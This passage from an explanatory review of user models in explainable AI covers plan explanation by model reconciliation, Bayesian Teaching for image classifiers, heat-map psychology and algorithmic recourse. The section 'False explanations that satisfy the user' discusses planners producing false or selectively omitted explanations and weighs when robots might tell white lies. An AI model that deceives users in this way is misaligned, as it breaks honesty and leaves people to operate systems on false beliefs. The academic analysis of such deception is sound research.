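Choudhury and colleagues' method looks for behaviour that is typical of the agent but surprising to the user. It scores each step by dividing the probability that the agent would take an action by the probability that the user is assumed to give it. An action with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 3, while one that the user already expects scores about 1. In a toy gridworld with three goals, the method brought a simulated user's beliefs closer to the true rewards than ordinary demonstrations did, but it has not yet been tested on people. It simulates the user's beliefs with Bayesian IRL, and most participants in Lage and colleagues' HIV experiment did not interpret demonstrations that way. For people like them, the method would measure surprise against beliefs they never formed.

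## Plans explained by correcting the user's picture of the task

A system that plans ahead can state some of the reasons for its behaviour, which an observer would otherwise have to work out. A planner starts from a model of the task, made up of the current situation, the goal and a list of actions. The model gives each action's effects and its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it. The planner then searches for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. People judge the plan by their own mental models of the task, so a good plan can look wasteful or impossible to someone who is missing a fact.

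*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as correcting the user's mental model of the task. The planner has its own model of the task and a user model, which is its estimate of the user's mental model. It looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan optimal to the user, and reports them. Unlike a machine teacher, which has to guess how people reason, this method assumes that they reason as well as the planner and estimates only what they believe about the task.

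### The shortest correction that works

Chakraborti and colleagues' example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to carry a block to another location. It could topple if it drove with its arm out and its torso raised. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The user model lacks three facts about the robot's actions:

- *Move* requires a tucked arm.
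- *Move* requires a lowered torso.
- *Tuck* lowers the torso as well as tucking the arm.

Another action, *crouch*, only lowers the torso. A user who knows none of the three facts expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put it down, so tucking seems unnecessary. The shortest explanation that works is that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the user knows this, their optimal plan has the same four actions as the robot's, so the robot leaves out the other two facts.

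To state this exactly, let C(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and C\*(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. Adding corrections *E* to the user model *U* gives a new model *U* + *E*. The explanation is

the smallest *E* for which C(π, *U* + *E*) = C\*(*U* + *E*).

The algorithm tries sets of corrections, smallest first, and solves a new planning problem to check each one. Ten differences between the models allow 1,024 such sets. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on simulated users, whom they created by deleting random preconditions and effects from three standard planning tasks. In a block-stacking task with ten differences, two or three corrections were enough. In a delivery task with five differences, the explanation needed four or all five, so it was little or no shorter than a full list of the differences. Computing time grew steeply with the number of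 differences, from 18 seconds with three to almost two hours with ten on one block-stacking problem.

### What a wrong estimate does

Suppose Fetch assumes that its user knows none of the three facts, and explains that moving requires a tucked arm. The table shows how this explanation works for the assumed user and two others.

| What the user already knows | View of the plan beforehand | View after the explanation |
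|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | Tucking wastes time | No plan is better |
| Only that moving requires a lowered torso | The plan fails, because the robot never crouches | The plan still fails |
| Only that moving requires a tucked arm | No plan is better | No plan is better |

The explanation fails the user who knows about the torso because she knows more than Fetch assumed. It omits the fact that tucking lowers the torso, and that fact alone would have satisfied her. The user who already knows about the arm gets a correct explanation that he didn't need.

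To compare the two failures, suppose that accepting the plan is worth 1 and that taking in each fact subtracts 0.1. The user who needed the fact about tucking ends up with −0.1 when she could have had 0.9, a loss of 1.0 from misspecification. The user who needed no explanation loses only 0.1. With these invented values, an uncertain explainer should say too much rather than too little. But Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, that redundant facts can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot, as well as take up their time.

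Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation, called monotonic, which stays valid whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. Their monotonic explanation for Fetch has two facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. In the block-stacking problems, monotonic explanations needed three to five corrections, while the shortest explanations needed two or three. Finding the monotonic ones took 5 to 18 minutes, compared with about two minutes at most for the shortest.

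Fetch could also pair the fact about tucking with the requirement for a tucked arm. This explanation is just as short and safe, but a user might prefer it. Someone who hears only about the torso could still ask why the robot didn't crouch, since that plan would have been equally good. The formal definition doesn't distinguish between the two explanations because it allows ties between plans. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), cites evidence that people value theoretically equivalent corrections differently.

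A wrong user model can also change what the robot does. Sreedharan and colleagues' book describes planners that weigh the cost of the plan, the cost of explaining it, and a penalty for whatever still looks odd to the user. In one example, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an outdated map. The robot's best route looks blocked on her map, and the route she expects is actually blocked. If the cost of explaining is high enough, the robot takes a third route and clears rubble from a passage on the way. That route will puzzle her less than one she thinks is blocked, though it isn't the best on either map. If she already has an up-to-date map and the robot doesn't know it, the robot clears the rubble unnecessarily.

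### Explanations that work for every user in a set

When a planner lacks a certain model of its user, it can list the possible models and search for one explanation that works for all of them. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conformant explanation. If the user may or may not know each of the three Fetch facts, there are eight possible users. Explaining that moving requires a tucked arm satisfies six of them, but not the two who know that moving requires a lowered torso and don't know that tucking the arm lowers it. Adding the fact about tucking satisfies all eight, but every user then gets two facts, even though four of the eight would have accepted the plan with no explanation.

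With *k* uncertain facts there are 2^*k* possible users, but the planner only has to check two extreme models. The strictest model includes every uncertain precondition and no uncertain helpful effect, so a plan that works there works for every user. The most permissive model includes every uncertain helpful effect and no uncertain precondition, so any plan that some user thinks would work also works there. If no plan in that model is better than the robot's, no user can think of a better one. Searching through the possible explanations still takes a lot of computation.

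If the designer can estimate how likely each possible user is, the planner can also measure an explanation's robustness, which is the total probability of the users it satisfies. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. If the eight Fetch users are equally likely, the single fact about the arm has a robustness of 0.75, which might be enough when a misunderstanding does little harm.

The same technique can find one explanation for a team whose members believe different things. Its guarantee covers only users whose beliefs are in the set it considers. Adding more possible misconceptions to that set covers more people, but in the worst case the planner has to report every difference between the models.

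### Asking the user first

Fetch could narrow the set by asking whether the user knows that moving requires a lowered torso. If so, it explains that tucking the arm lowers the torso. If not, it explains that moving requires a tucked arm. One question and one fact then satisfy all eight users, who would otherwise need two facts.

Some questions are more of a gamble. In another of the book's rescue examples, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, its plan already makes sense to her and it has nothing to explain. If she doesn't, it has to give the full explanation after all, and the question has only made the exchange longer. An ordinary search that counts both outcomes in full would reject such a question. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore score a question as

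cost after the better answer + γ × cost after the worse answer,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, the robot plans as if it will always get the answer it hopes for. The designer has to choose γ, which is in effect a judgement about how much the user minds being asked questions that turn out not to help.

### Working back from the plan the user prefers

People who object to a plan often have another one in mind, and that plan is evidence of what they believe. A user who asks why Fetch doesn't just pick up the block, move and put it down probably doesn't know that moving has special requirements.

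Sreedharan and colleagues describe a method that assumes the user's model is the robot's model with some properties missing, such as the position of the arm. Leaving out properties can only remove obstacles, so this user already accepts that the robot's plan would work. The explanation only has to show why the alternative would not. The algorithm finds the smallest set of missing properties that, once added, rules out the alternative. For this user, that set could be just the arm's position.

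The method doesn't need a detailed estimate of what the user knows in advance, and it still refutes the alternative if she knows more than it assumes. But she has to propose an alternative, and each answer may prompt another proposal. The method is less reliable when the user has a false belief rather than a gap in her knowledge. Suppose she proposes that Fetch crouch and then move, because she thinks tucking leaves the torso raised. Fetch can refute this by explaining that moving requires a tucked arm. But she will now think the robot has to both tuck and crouch, so its own plan will look broken to her. The book's remedy is to let her ask about any step she thinks is impossible, which takes another round.

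The planner can also answer such questions without estimating the user's beliefs. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the question as an extra constraint on the task. If the user asks why the robot used a particular action, the planner can look for a plan without that action and compare it with the original. This requires another run of the planner for each question. The comparison shows how much worse the plan would be if it followed the user's preference, but she may still have to work out why.

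### Learning which steps puzzle people

Few people could write out everything they believe about a robot's task, but most can say which of its actions puzzle them. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) use these reactions instead of an explicit account of the user's beliefs. In their example, a warehouse robot carries boxes to a chute but sometimes detours to a station that charges its battery and inspects fragile boxes. A new employee may not know that the station does either.

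The researchers show earlier users some explanatory messages and then some of the robot's steps, and ask which steps make sense. From the answers, they train a labelling model, which predicts whether a user who has seen a given set of messages will find a given step explicable. The robot can then choose the set of messages that minimises

cost of the messages + α × number of steps predicted to look inexplicable,

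where α sets how much a puzzling step matters. The labelling model is still a user model, but it represents people's reactions without saying what they believe.

This method uses data from earlier users instead of knowledge of the new user. In the warehouse simulations, each training set had 900 labelled steps. The earlier users also have to resemble the new user. For mixed audiences, the researchers suggest grouping users and training a separate model for each group, but then the robot would have to work out which group a new user belongs to.

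### Putting probabilities on the user's beliefs

A user model can also represent degrees of confidence. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) argue that a fixed estimate of a user's beliefs is more likely to be wrong than a probabilistic one. Their user model assigns a weight to each statement the user may believe. These weights determine the probability of every possible state of affairs, and the most probable states are those that satisfy the statements with the greatest weights.

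One of their examples is purely symbolic, but it fits the warehouse. Suppose the robot takes a box to the inspection station because the box is fragile and fragile boxes need inspection. The user model gives equal weight to two other statements, that the box came from a certain shelf and that boxes from that shelf are never fragile. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the robot needing to visit the station.

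Telling the user only that the box is fragile leaves this probability at 0.5, because she doesn't know the inspection rule. Telling her only the rule raises it to 0.55, because she doubts that the box is fragile. Telling her both facts raises it to 1 if she accepts them, but under the user model the probability that both are true is only about 0.1. The robot should therefore also tell her that fragile boxes do come from that shelf. Correcting her belief about the shelf raises the probability of the two facts to 0.5.

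A fixed user model cannot represent this reluctance. But someone has to supply the weights, and Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the explainer already has them, along with a vocabulary it shares with the user. Confident but mistaken weights could mislead the robot as badly as a fixed estimate. The calculation is also harder, because the number of possible states doubles with each new yes-or-no property. The researchers tested their algorithms on computational benchmarks, which don't show whether real users' beliefs follow the weights.

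### Studies with people

Knowing a person's beliefs isn't enough to determine how to explain a plan to them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up to the original work, points out that the explainer also has to allow for people's cognitive abilities and preferences, which are often hard to capture.

Sreedharan and colleagues' book describes two studies in which participants worked with maps of a building. In one, they played the commander and judged whether a simulated robot's routes were possible and optimal, under a reward scheme that discouraged wrong answers. They could ask for explanations, which revealed details missing from their map. Most participants judged the routes correctly, and most found the explanations useful and easy to understand. In the other study, participants saw both the true map and the map their teammate would see, and had to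 explain why a route was optimal. When they were asked to give as little information as possible, most of their explanations were the shortest that would make the route look optimal. The book gives no percentages for these results.

These results suggest that people can use such corrections and sometimes choose them unprompted. But the experimenters supplied the maps, so the explainer knew what the listener's map left out. The studies didn't test what happens when the explainer's model of the user is wrong.

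Sreedharan and colleagues tested their labelling model in the warehouse scenario with 45 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned four facts about the robot and took a short test, so that everyone started with the same knowledge. They then watched eight runs and marked any steps they found inexplicable. After the first run, they also began to receive messages, drawn in random order from a set of seven. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing inexplicable in the first run and trained a decision tree on the answers of the other 38. Its average score in ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, was 0.935.

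That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people called a step explicable, because a model that always gave the most common answer might also score well. The exclusions also made the group more uniform. This robot would give an unnecessary explanation to people who see nothing odd in the detour.

The tree's most interesting prediction was that telling people only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station would be enough to explain the detour. People could infer that this box must be fragile. The formal method would have reported more, because it requires the user to receive every fact that the plan depends on. A user model trained on people's reactions can therefore capture inferences that its designers never wrote down. But no participant received an explanation chosen by the tree, so the study tested the tree's predictions and not its usefulness.

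No one in these three studies received an explanation meant for a different kind of user, either. Huang and colleagues and Lage and colleagues made that comparison for examples of behaviour, and found that real people often differed from the simulations. For plans explained by correcting the user's picture of the task, the size of the loss from a wrong user model is still unknown.

### False explanations that satisfy the user

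Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the planner's own model. They note that without this restriction, the planner could produce explanations that are false by its own model.

Suppose a user knows none of the three facts, and Fetch tells them it can put a block down only with its arm tucked. This is false, but once the user believes it, the shortest plans they can find have four actions, and the robot's plan is one of them. By the formal test, the false explanation is as good as the true one, and it is just as short. The harm comes later, if the user drives the robot with its arm out and tucks the arm only on arrival.

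In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues consider when such lies might be acceptable. A robot might lie to steer a teammate towards a more useful action, or tell a white lie because the true explanation would take too long to follow. They compare this with the old debate about what doctors should tell their patients. The planner has many more falsehoods than truths to search through, so a true explanation may be easier to compute than a lie, but this offers little protection because they also suggest ways to narrow the search for lies. They say it isn't clear whether people want AI systems to tell white lies, and they ask designers not to let systems exploit their knowledge of users to cause harm.

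The shortest true explanation may succeed only because the user is wrong about something else. The book says one could call this lying by omission. Chakraborti and colleagues had already defended selective explanation as normal and useful: doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. Their defence is persuasive when the omitted details don't matter to the listener, but weaker when she will go on to operate the robot, because her next task may depend on those details.

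Restricting explanations to the planner's own model prevents deliberate lies, but not honest mistakes. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the labelling method requires its messages to be true, because it learns only whether people find the robot's steps explicable after receiving them. Forward simulation on a different task could expose some falsehoods. For example, a user who believed the story about putting blocks down would make a mistake when planning a trip without a block.

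### A language model in place of the user model

In a kitchen, the robot may be wrong rather than the user. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. The system has no explicit user model. When someone asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, the question implies that the person thinks the robot has seen a cup and knows how to grasp it. A language model compares these assumptions with the robot's records.

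The system makes the comparison in a fixed order, first checking whether the robot's model includes this kind of object and then whether the robot could in fact perform the action. If it couldn't, the system checks whether the robot has detected the object in the room, and finally whether a precondition of the action is missing. It reports the first mismatch that would explain the problem. The user can disagree, for example by saying that the microwave is open, and the system can then correct the robot's record or suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. Chakraborti and colleagues' method has no step for handling such disagreement, because it treats the planner's model as the truth.

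Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, running each three times. It was correct in every run where the robot had failed to detect an object, and in 79% of runs where a precondition was missing. Its suggestions for recovery were correct in 78% of runs. A vision-language model given the same images and questions, but not the robot's records, did considerably worse on every test.

Many of the errors about preconditions seemed to come from unusual names in those records. The robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, "bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. A short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy from 79% to 92%, but the test covered only 11 situations. The system avoids the long search for a minimal explanation and doesn't need a prior estimate of the user's beliefs, but it can misread what the user means. It can also leave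 out something the user needs, because it stops at the first mismatch.

The scores are averages of two sets of labels recording whether each answer matched the expected explanation or suggestion. One set came from a team member and the other from the language model that had produced the answers, and the two sets agreed closely. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so they don't know whether the people who depend on the robot would draw the right conclusions from its answers.

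## Example images and heat maps chosen with a Bayesian model of the viewer

A planner can correct a user's understanding of its task by choosing from a list of facts, but an image classifier has no such list. It computes a label from pixels using millions of learned numbers, and anyone who looks at the image already has a view of what the label should be. Common explanations are example images from the classifier's training data and heat maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the label. Bayesian Teaching uses a model of the viewer to choose either kind of explanation.

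### The selection rule

Yang and colleagues, who proposed the framework, divide every explanation method into four components:

- The target inference Θ is what the user should conclude, for example that the classifier labels a certain picture "flagpole".
- The explanation *x* is what the user sees, such as a few training pictures.
- The learner model P_L(Θ | *x*) is the probability that the user reaches Θ after seeing *x*. This is the user model.
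- The teacher model P_T(*x* | Θ) is the rule for choosing *x*.

The learner starts with beliefs P_L(Θ) and revises them by Bayes' rule:

P_L(Θ | *x*) = P_L(*x* | Θ) P_L(Θ) / Σ over Θ′ of P_L(*x* | Θ′) P_L(Θ′).

The teacher then favours explanations in proportion to how well they would work on that learner:

P_T(*x* | Θ) = P_L(Θ | *x*) P(*x*) / Σ over *x*′ of P_L(Θ | *x*′) P(*x*′).

The term P(*x*) lets the designer prefer some explanations in advance, such as simpler ones.

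Suppose a classifier gives the label "flagpole" to a picture of a barn with a tall weathervane. The teacher will show one barn picture and chooses one of three flagpole pictures to put beside it. The learner model scores how well the weathervane picture fits each category, based on that category's example. The fit with the barn example is 0.2, the learner starts from even odds, and the teacher has no prior preference. All the numbers are invented.

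| Flagpole picture | Fit | Learner's probability of "flagpole" | Teacher's probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pole in a field | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Close-up of a flag | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Pole on a farmhouse roof | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 | 0.52 |

A teacher that always picks the best candidate shows the farmhouse, while one that samples candidates according to the last column shows it about half the time.

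Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, worked out how much this hedge matters for idealised teachers and learners who reason about each other. Their models raise the learner's probabilities to a power λ before turning them into choices. In the example, λ = 1 gives the last column of the table, while λ = 5 raises the farmhouse's share to 88%. They prove that at a fixed λ, small differences between the two parties' assumptions change the best plans only slightly. But a large λ magnifies the differences, and as λ approaches infinity, teacher and learner can end up with completely mismatched plans. Their simulations showed the same pattern, but these altered randomly chosen entries in a table of assumptions, and a designer's errors about people may be less random.

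### Why people expect a classifier to agree with them

Few viewers would start from even odds about the weathervane picture, because they can see a barn and tend to assume that the classifier will label it as one. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. Someone who recognises every picture and always projects will predict all of the classifier's correct labels and none of its mistakes. A model of the user's starting beliefs is useful because it shows where explanation is needed. The user already expects the correct labels on easy pictures, and is most wrong when the classifier mislabels a picture that looks easy.

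The habit extends beyond pictures. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had people make economic choices involving risk, delay, generosity and strategy, then paid them for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Individuals' predictions also followed their own choices, about as strongly as when they predicted other people's. Those with more experience of generative AI predicted no better. GPT-4o is now an old model, but He and colleagues expect the link between people's own choices and their predictions to outlast it, because people with different preferences will still predict different answers from the same system.

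Belief projection changes what an example can achieve. If a viewer gives "flagpole" a probability of only 0.2 beforehand, the farmhouse picture raises it to 0.43 rather than 0.75, so the viewer still expects "barn". The farmhouse is still the best of the three pictures, though, because with two possible labels, a different starting belief moves every candidate's result up or down without changing their order. A teacher that always picks the top candidate will therefore choose the same example even if it gets the starting belief wrong. The error matters only if the teacher must also decide how many examples to show or whether to explain at all.

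### Testing the chosen examples on people

The learner model in the 2021 experiments started from even odds. Yang and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, and pictures from the ImageNet collection. They recruited 656 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 631, dropping those who averaged less than a second per picture. Each participant predicted, without feedback, which of two labels a "robot" would give each of 150 pictures. The robot mislabeled 100 of them.

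The 15 conditions differed in their category names (real or "Category A" and "Category B"), heat maps (none, coloured or blurred) and examples. Some participants saw no examples, and the rest saw two from each category. "Helpful" sets gave the modelled learner a probability above 0.8 of reaching the classifier's label. The researchers spread the "random" sets evenly over the whole range of this probability, from 0 to 1, instead of using ordinary random draws, so about half should have pointed the modelled learner to the wrong answer.

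The main comparison was between people who saw no explanation and people who saw both helpful examples and heat maps, all with real category names.

| Predictions that matched the classifier | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and heat maps (66 people) | Perfect belief projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% | 0% |
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% | 33% |

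Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved prediction by weakening belief projection. The explanations did weaken it, but they made people more doubtful of the classifier in general and hardly better at telling which pictures it got wrong. By the paper's regression coefficients, the explanations raised the odds of predicting a mistake by about 63% where the classifier had made one and by about 54% where it had not.

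General doubt about the labels helps when two thirds of them are wrong. But if people's accuracy on each kind of picture stayed as it is in the table, the same explanations would lower their overall accuracy with any classifier that errs on fewer than about 36% of pictures. At an error rate of 10%, the explanations would lower it by 4.6 percentage points.

Most of the doubt came from the heat maps. Across all conditions, they raised the odds that people would predict a mistake by about 54% on misclassified pictures and 75% on correctly classified ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the maps reveal the classifier's attention to odd features. Without the maps, people were especially likely to expect a correct label when they could easily tell the categories apart. The maps weakened this effect of familiarity.

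The examples are the better test of the user model, because the researchers varied how good the examples were according to that model. Showing examples at all made no significant difference, whether the classifier was right or wrong. When the classifier was right, helpful sets roughly doubled participants' odds of a correct prediction compared with random sets (a coefficient of 0.77 in log odds, p < 0.0001), but they made no significant difference when it was wrong (0.06, p = 0.08). Some of the doubling probably occurred because the random sets included misleading ones, which made predictions worse. The regressions accounted for differences between participants but not between individual pictures, so the smallest p-values overstate the certainty.

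The user model's forecasts also failed when the classifier was wrong, showing no relation to people's accuracy (p = 0.89). When the classifier was right, the model's probability for a set of examples predicted how well people did with it, including which sets would mislead them. Yang and colleagues' description of the model as well calibrated to users therefore holds only for pictures on which most people would have predicted the label anyway. Examples did help with unfamiliar categories that the classifier got right, such as two similar breeds of terrier, perhaps by teaching viewers the difference.

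In a separate study, 74 people picked which of two pairs of examples they thought had influenced the robot more. They chose the helpful pair over a misleading one 64% of the time, but over a random one only 53% of the time. So the user model worked better for ruling out bad examples than for finding ones that people would prefer to random ones.

### A classifier as the model of its own viewer

The learner model may have failed on misclassified pictures because it used the same network as the classifier, with the same parameters, and so measured resemblance by the classifier's own features. Yang and colleagues chose this network because it was trained on human labels and reproduces them accurately, and they found that categories that were hard for the network were generally hard for people too. But when the network misclassifies a picture, it groups it with things that people would keep apart.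 If a thin vertical line leads the network to put the weathervane picture among the flagpoles, the learner model will predict that the flagpole examples persuade the viewer, while a human viewer sees two barns, two flagpoles and another barn. Lage and colleagues ran into a similar problem with people who compared the shapes of bar charts instead of the heights of the bars.

The missing belief projection doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. If someone started with a probability of 0.33, the average for misclassified pictures, and weighed a set of examples at the 0.8 threshold as the learner model does, they would end up at about 0.66. People ended up far below that, although the 0.33 average includes pictures on which nearly everyone started close to zero.

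The same group then applied the method to chest X-rays. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked seven radiology residents and a medical student to predict a network's diagnoses of pneumothorax, or air trapped around a lung. Participants predicted 6 of 8 diagnoses on average. The network was wrong in half of these cases, so someone who diagnosed every case correctly and assumed the network agreed would have scored 4. But the study had no group without explanations, participants got feedback after every prediction, and the heat map marked the area the network had identified as pneumothorax, which nearly reveals its diagnosis.

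Participants also decided whether to certify the network for similar images. They were more likely to certify it when its diagnosis was right, but adding the examples to the heat map made no reliable difference. Their decisions mostly followed whether they agreed with the diagnosis. The study therefore offers little evidence that choosing examples with a user model helped.

### Comparing a heat map with the one you would have drawn

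Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, replaced the borrowed network with a model of how people read heat maps. They acknowledge that the earlier learner model's predictions correlated only weakly with human judgements. In the new theory, people first assume that the classifier would choose the same label as they would. They then compare the heat map with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and become more inclined to think the classifier chose the label whose imagined map is more similar to the one shown.

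For a picture **x**, a heat map **e** and a label *c*, the viewer's belief about the classifier's label is

P(*c* | **e**, **x**) = p(**e** | *c*, **x**) P(*c* | **x**) / Σ over *c*′ of p(**e** | *c*′, **x**) P(*c*′ | **x**).

P(*c* | **x**) is the belief before seeing the map. The likelihood depends on the similarity between the classifier's map and the viewer's own map for that label:

p(**e** | *c*, **x**) = λ e^(−λ(1 − similarity)).

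Here λ controls how quickly a map's influence falls as it becomes less similar to the one the viewer would have drawn. It is a different constant from the λ in Wang and colleagues' analysis. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, under which people extend what they know about one thing to another less as the two become less alike. The measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps emphasise the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 when they don't overlap.

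With two labels, only the difference between the similarities matters. Suppose the heat map for the weathervane picture has a similarity of 0.8 to the map a viewer would draw for "flagpole" and 0.4 to the one they would draw for "barn", and that λ = 5. Seeing the heat map then multiplies the viewer's odds of "flagpole" by e^(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.65. If the heat map had resembled both drawings equally, the probability would have stayed at 0.2.

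To test this, the researchers used 89 pictures, 59 of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. They took the starting beliefs from 41 people who predicted the labels without explanations. For the drawings, 65 other people outlined the regions that mattered for the true label, and another 72 did so for the alternative. A final group of 46 predicted the labels with heat maps, and the researchers tested the theory against that group's answers. They had preregistered their hypotheses and models.

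On misclassified pictures, heat maps raised the accuracy of people's predictions from 33% to 47%, and the theory predicted 45%. On correctly classified pictures, accuracy fell from 86% to 83%, and the theory predicted 84%. In this study the maps helped people tell mistakes from correct classifications as well as making them more doubtful overall, since the odds of predicting a mistake rose by about 80% on misclassified pictures but only about 25% on correctly classified ones. Across individual pictures, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy. This correlation overstates how well the theory explains the effect of heat maps, because the theory also uses the first group's answers about the same pictures, and those answers alone would predict accuracy fairly well.

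The theory also models an average user. To remove careless participants, the researchers excluded people whose drawings were far from the consensus, including 95 of the 160 who outlined the true label. Some of the people excluded may have been paying attention but looking at something else. The stricter threshold the researchers had registered would have excluded even more people, and it gave similar results.

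### What the altered models reveal about misspecification

Ablations, which remove or replace one part of the theory at a time, give a fairer measure of what it adds. The researchers fitted λ on 88 pictures, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every picture. The table gives each ablation's increase in mean squared error over the full theory.

| Altered model | Extra error | p |
|---|---|---|
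| Ignores the heat map and keeps the starting belief | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Measures similarity by adding up pixel-by-pixel differences | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Uses a generalisation law that doesn't fall steadily as similarity falls | 0.015 | 0.003 |

The model with the cruder measure of similarity kept about two thirds of the improvement over ignoring the map, while the model with the wrong generalisation law kept none. At least for pictures like these, a designer who has to approximate can therefore model how people compare maps more roughly than how they draw conclusions from the comparison.

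But these prediction errors don't show how much harm a misspecified model would do. Everyone in the final group saw the same heat map for a given picture, and it came from a method almost identical to RISE, not from a selection by any of the models. The pixel-difference model might rank the available maps in the same order as the full model, in which case its extra error wouldn't change which map was selected. Or its largest errors might occur on the few pictures where the choice of map matters most. To find out, researchers could produce several heat maps for each picture, use the full model and each altered model to select one, and show the selections to separate groups.

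The full theory hasn't passed that test either, although there seems to be room for improvement. Accuracy was lower with the heat map than without it on 33 of the 89 pictures. Some of those drops must be due to chance, since each figure is based on only about 40 people, but an explainer that could predict the real ones could show a different map or none. It would first need an estimate of what people would draw, which at present means asking them to outline every picture for every label. Yang and colleagues recognise that this limits the method's use.

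The candidate heat maps would also have to be faithful to what the classifier used. If the explainer could use invented maps, it could persuade viewers of the label by highlighting the weathervane, even when the classifier had used other parts of the image.

Resemblance to human drawings can be a drawback even in a faithful heat map. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) ranks heat-map methods for detectors of synthetic images by their cosine similarity to regions that survey participants marked, and treats the most similar method as the most understandable to people. Under Yang and colleagues' theory, a map that resembles the viewer's own drawing for the correct label will persuade the viewer that the classifier chose that label, which helps when the classifier is right but misleads when it is wrong.

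A heat map may also answer a different question from the one the viewer has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates maps that explain why a label fits from maps that explain why it fits better than another label, and warns that people can misinterpret a map that doesn't match their question. Participants in both of Yang and colleagues' studies had to choose between two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", but the heat maps they saw showed only what supported one of the thousand labels ResNet-50 can give. To choose between a map for "flagpole" and a map for "flagpole rather than barn", a teacher would need a learner model that represents the viewer's question.

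## Advice on reversing a decision, and the costs it assumes people face

A rejected loan applicant may care more about how to get approved than about why the lender refused. A counterfactual explanation describes an altered version of the case that the system would decide differently, usually the one with the smallest change. It tells users the outcome that they would have to predict in counterfactual simulation. Algorithmic recourse turns this into advice by looking for the easiest change the applicant could make to reverse the decision.

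Good advice has to account for how features affect each other. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, give the example of telling someone to increase both salary and savings, which ignores that savings depend on salary. They consider counterfactuals that ignore causation useful for auditing a system but not for guiding an applicant.

If *x* is the applicant's current data and *h* is the system's decision rule, a recourse method looks for

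the action *A* with the lowest cost(*A*, *x*) for which *h*(*x* after *A*) ≠ *h*(*x*).

Many methods also require the action to be possible and the resulting profile to be realistic. The cost function represents the applicant's effort, which the designer can't observe and has to assume. Some designers count the features that change. Others add up the sizes of the changes, or measure how many percentiles of the population the applicant would have to move through. Any such function is a user model, because it is built on assumptions about what is hard for a person. A count of features, for example, assigns the same cost to earning a doctorate as to giving up a side job.

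Suppose a lender's method measures the cost of an action by the effort it takes, and assumes a cost of 2 for raising income and 3 for clearing a card debt. It therefore recommends raising income. For the real applicant the costs are 8 and 1, so the advice takes her 7 more units of effort than necessary. This extra effort is the cost of misspecification, and De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) call it regret in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*. In their example, a lender advises a man to reduce his monthly expenses, but those expenses are medical bills from a recent illness, which nothing in his profile would have revealed.

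If the lender had offered both options, the applicant in the first example would have cleared her debt and lost only the time it took to read about the other one.

### Choosing options for many possible applicants

Offering a choice helps only if the list includes something the applicant can do cheaply. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, choose the list by imagining many applicants with the same profile but different costs. They draw *M* possible cost functions at random and look for the set of options *S* that minimises the expected minimum cost:

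(1 / *M*) × Σ over *i* of (the lowest cost of any option in *S* under cost function *i*).

An extension of the loan example shows how this works. Applicant C is the real one, and the lender can list two options.

| Possible applicant | Raise income | Work overtime | Clear card debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Overtime and debt are the best pair, with lowest costs of 3, 3 and 1 and an average of 2.3. If the lender had imagined only A and B, the best pair would have been income and overtime, with an average of 2.5. The real applicant would then have faced a cost of 8 instead of 1, as she did with the single recommendation.

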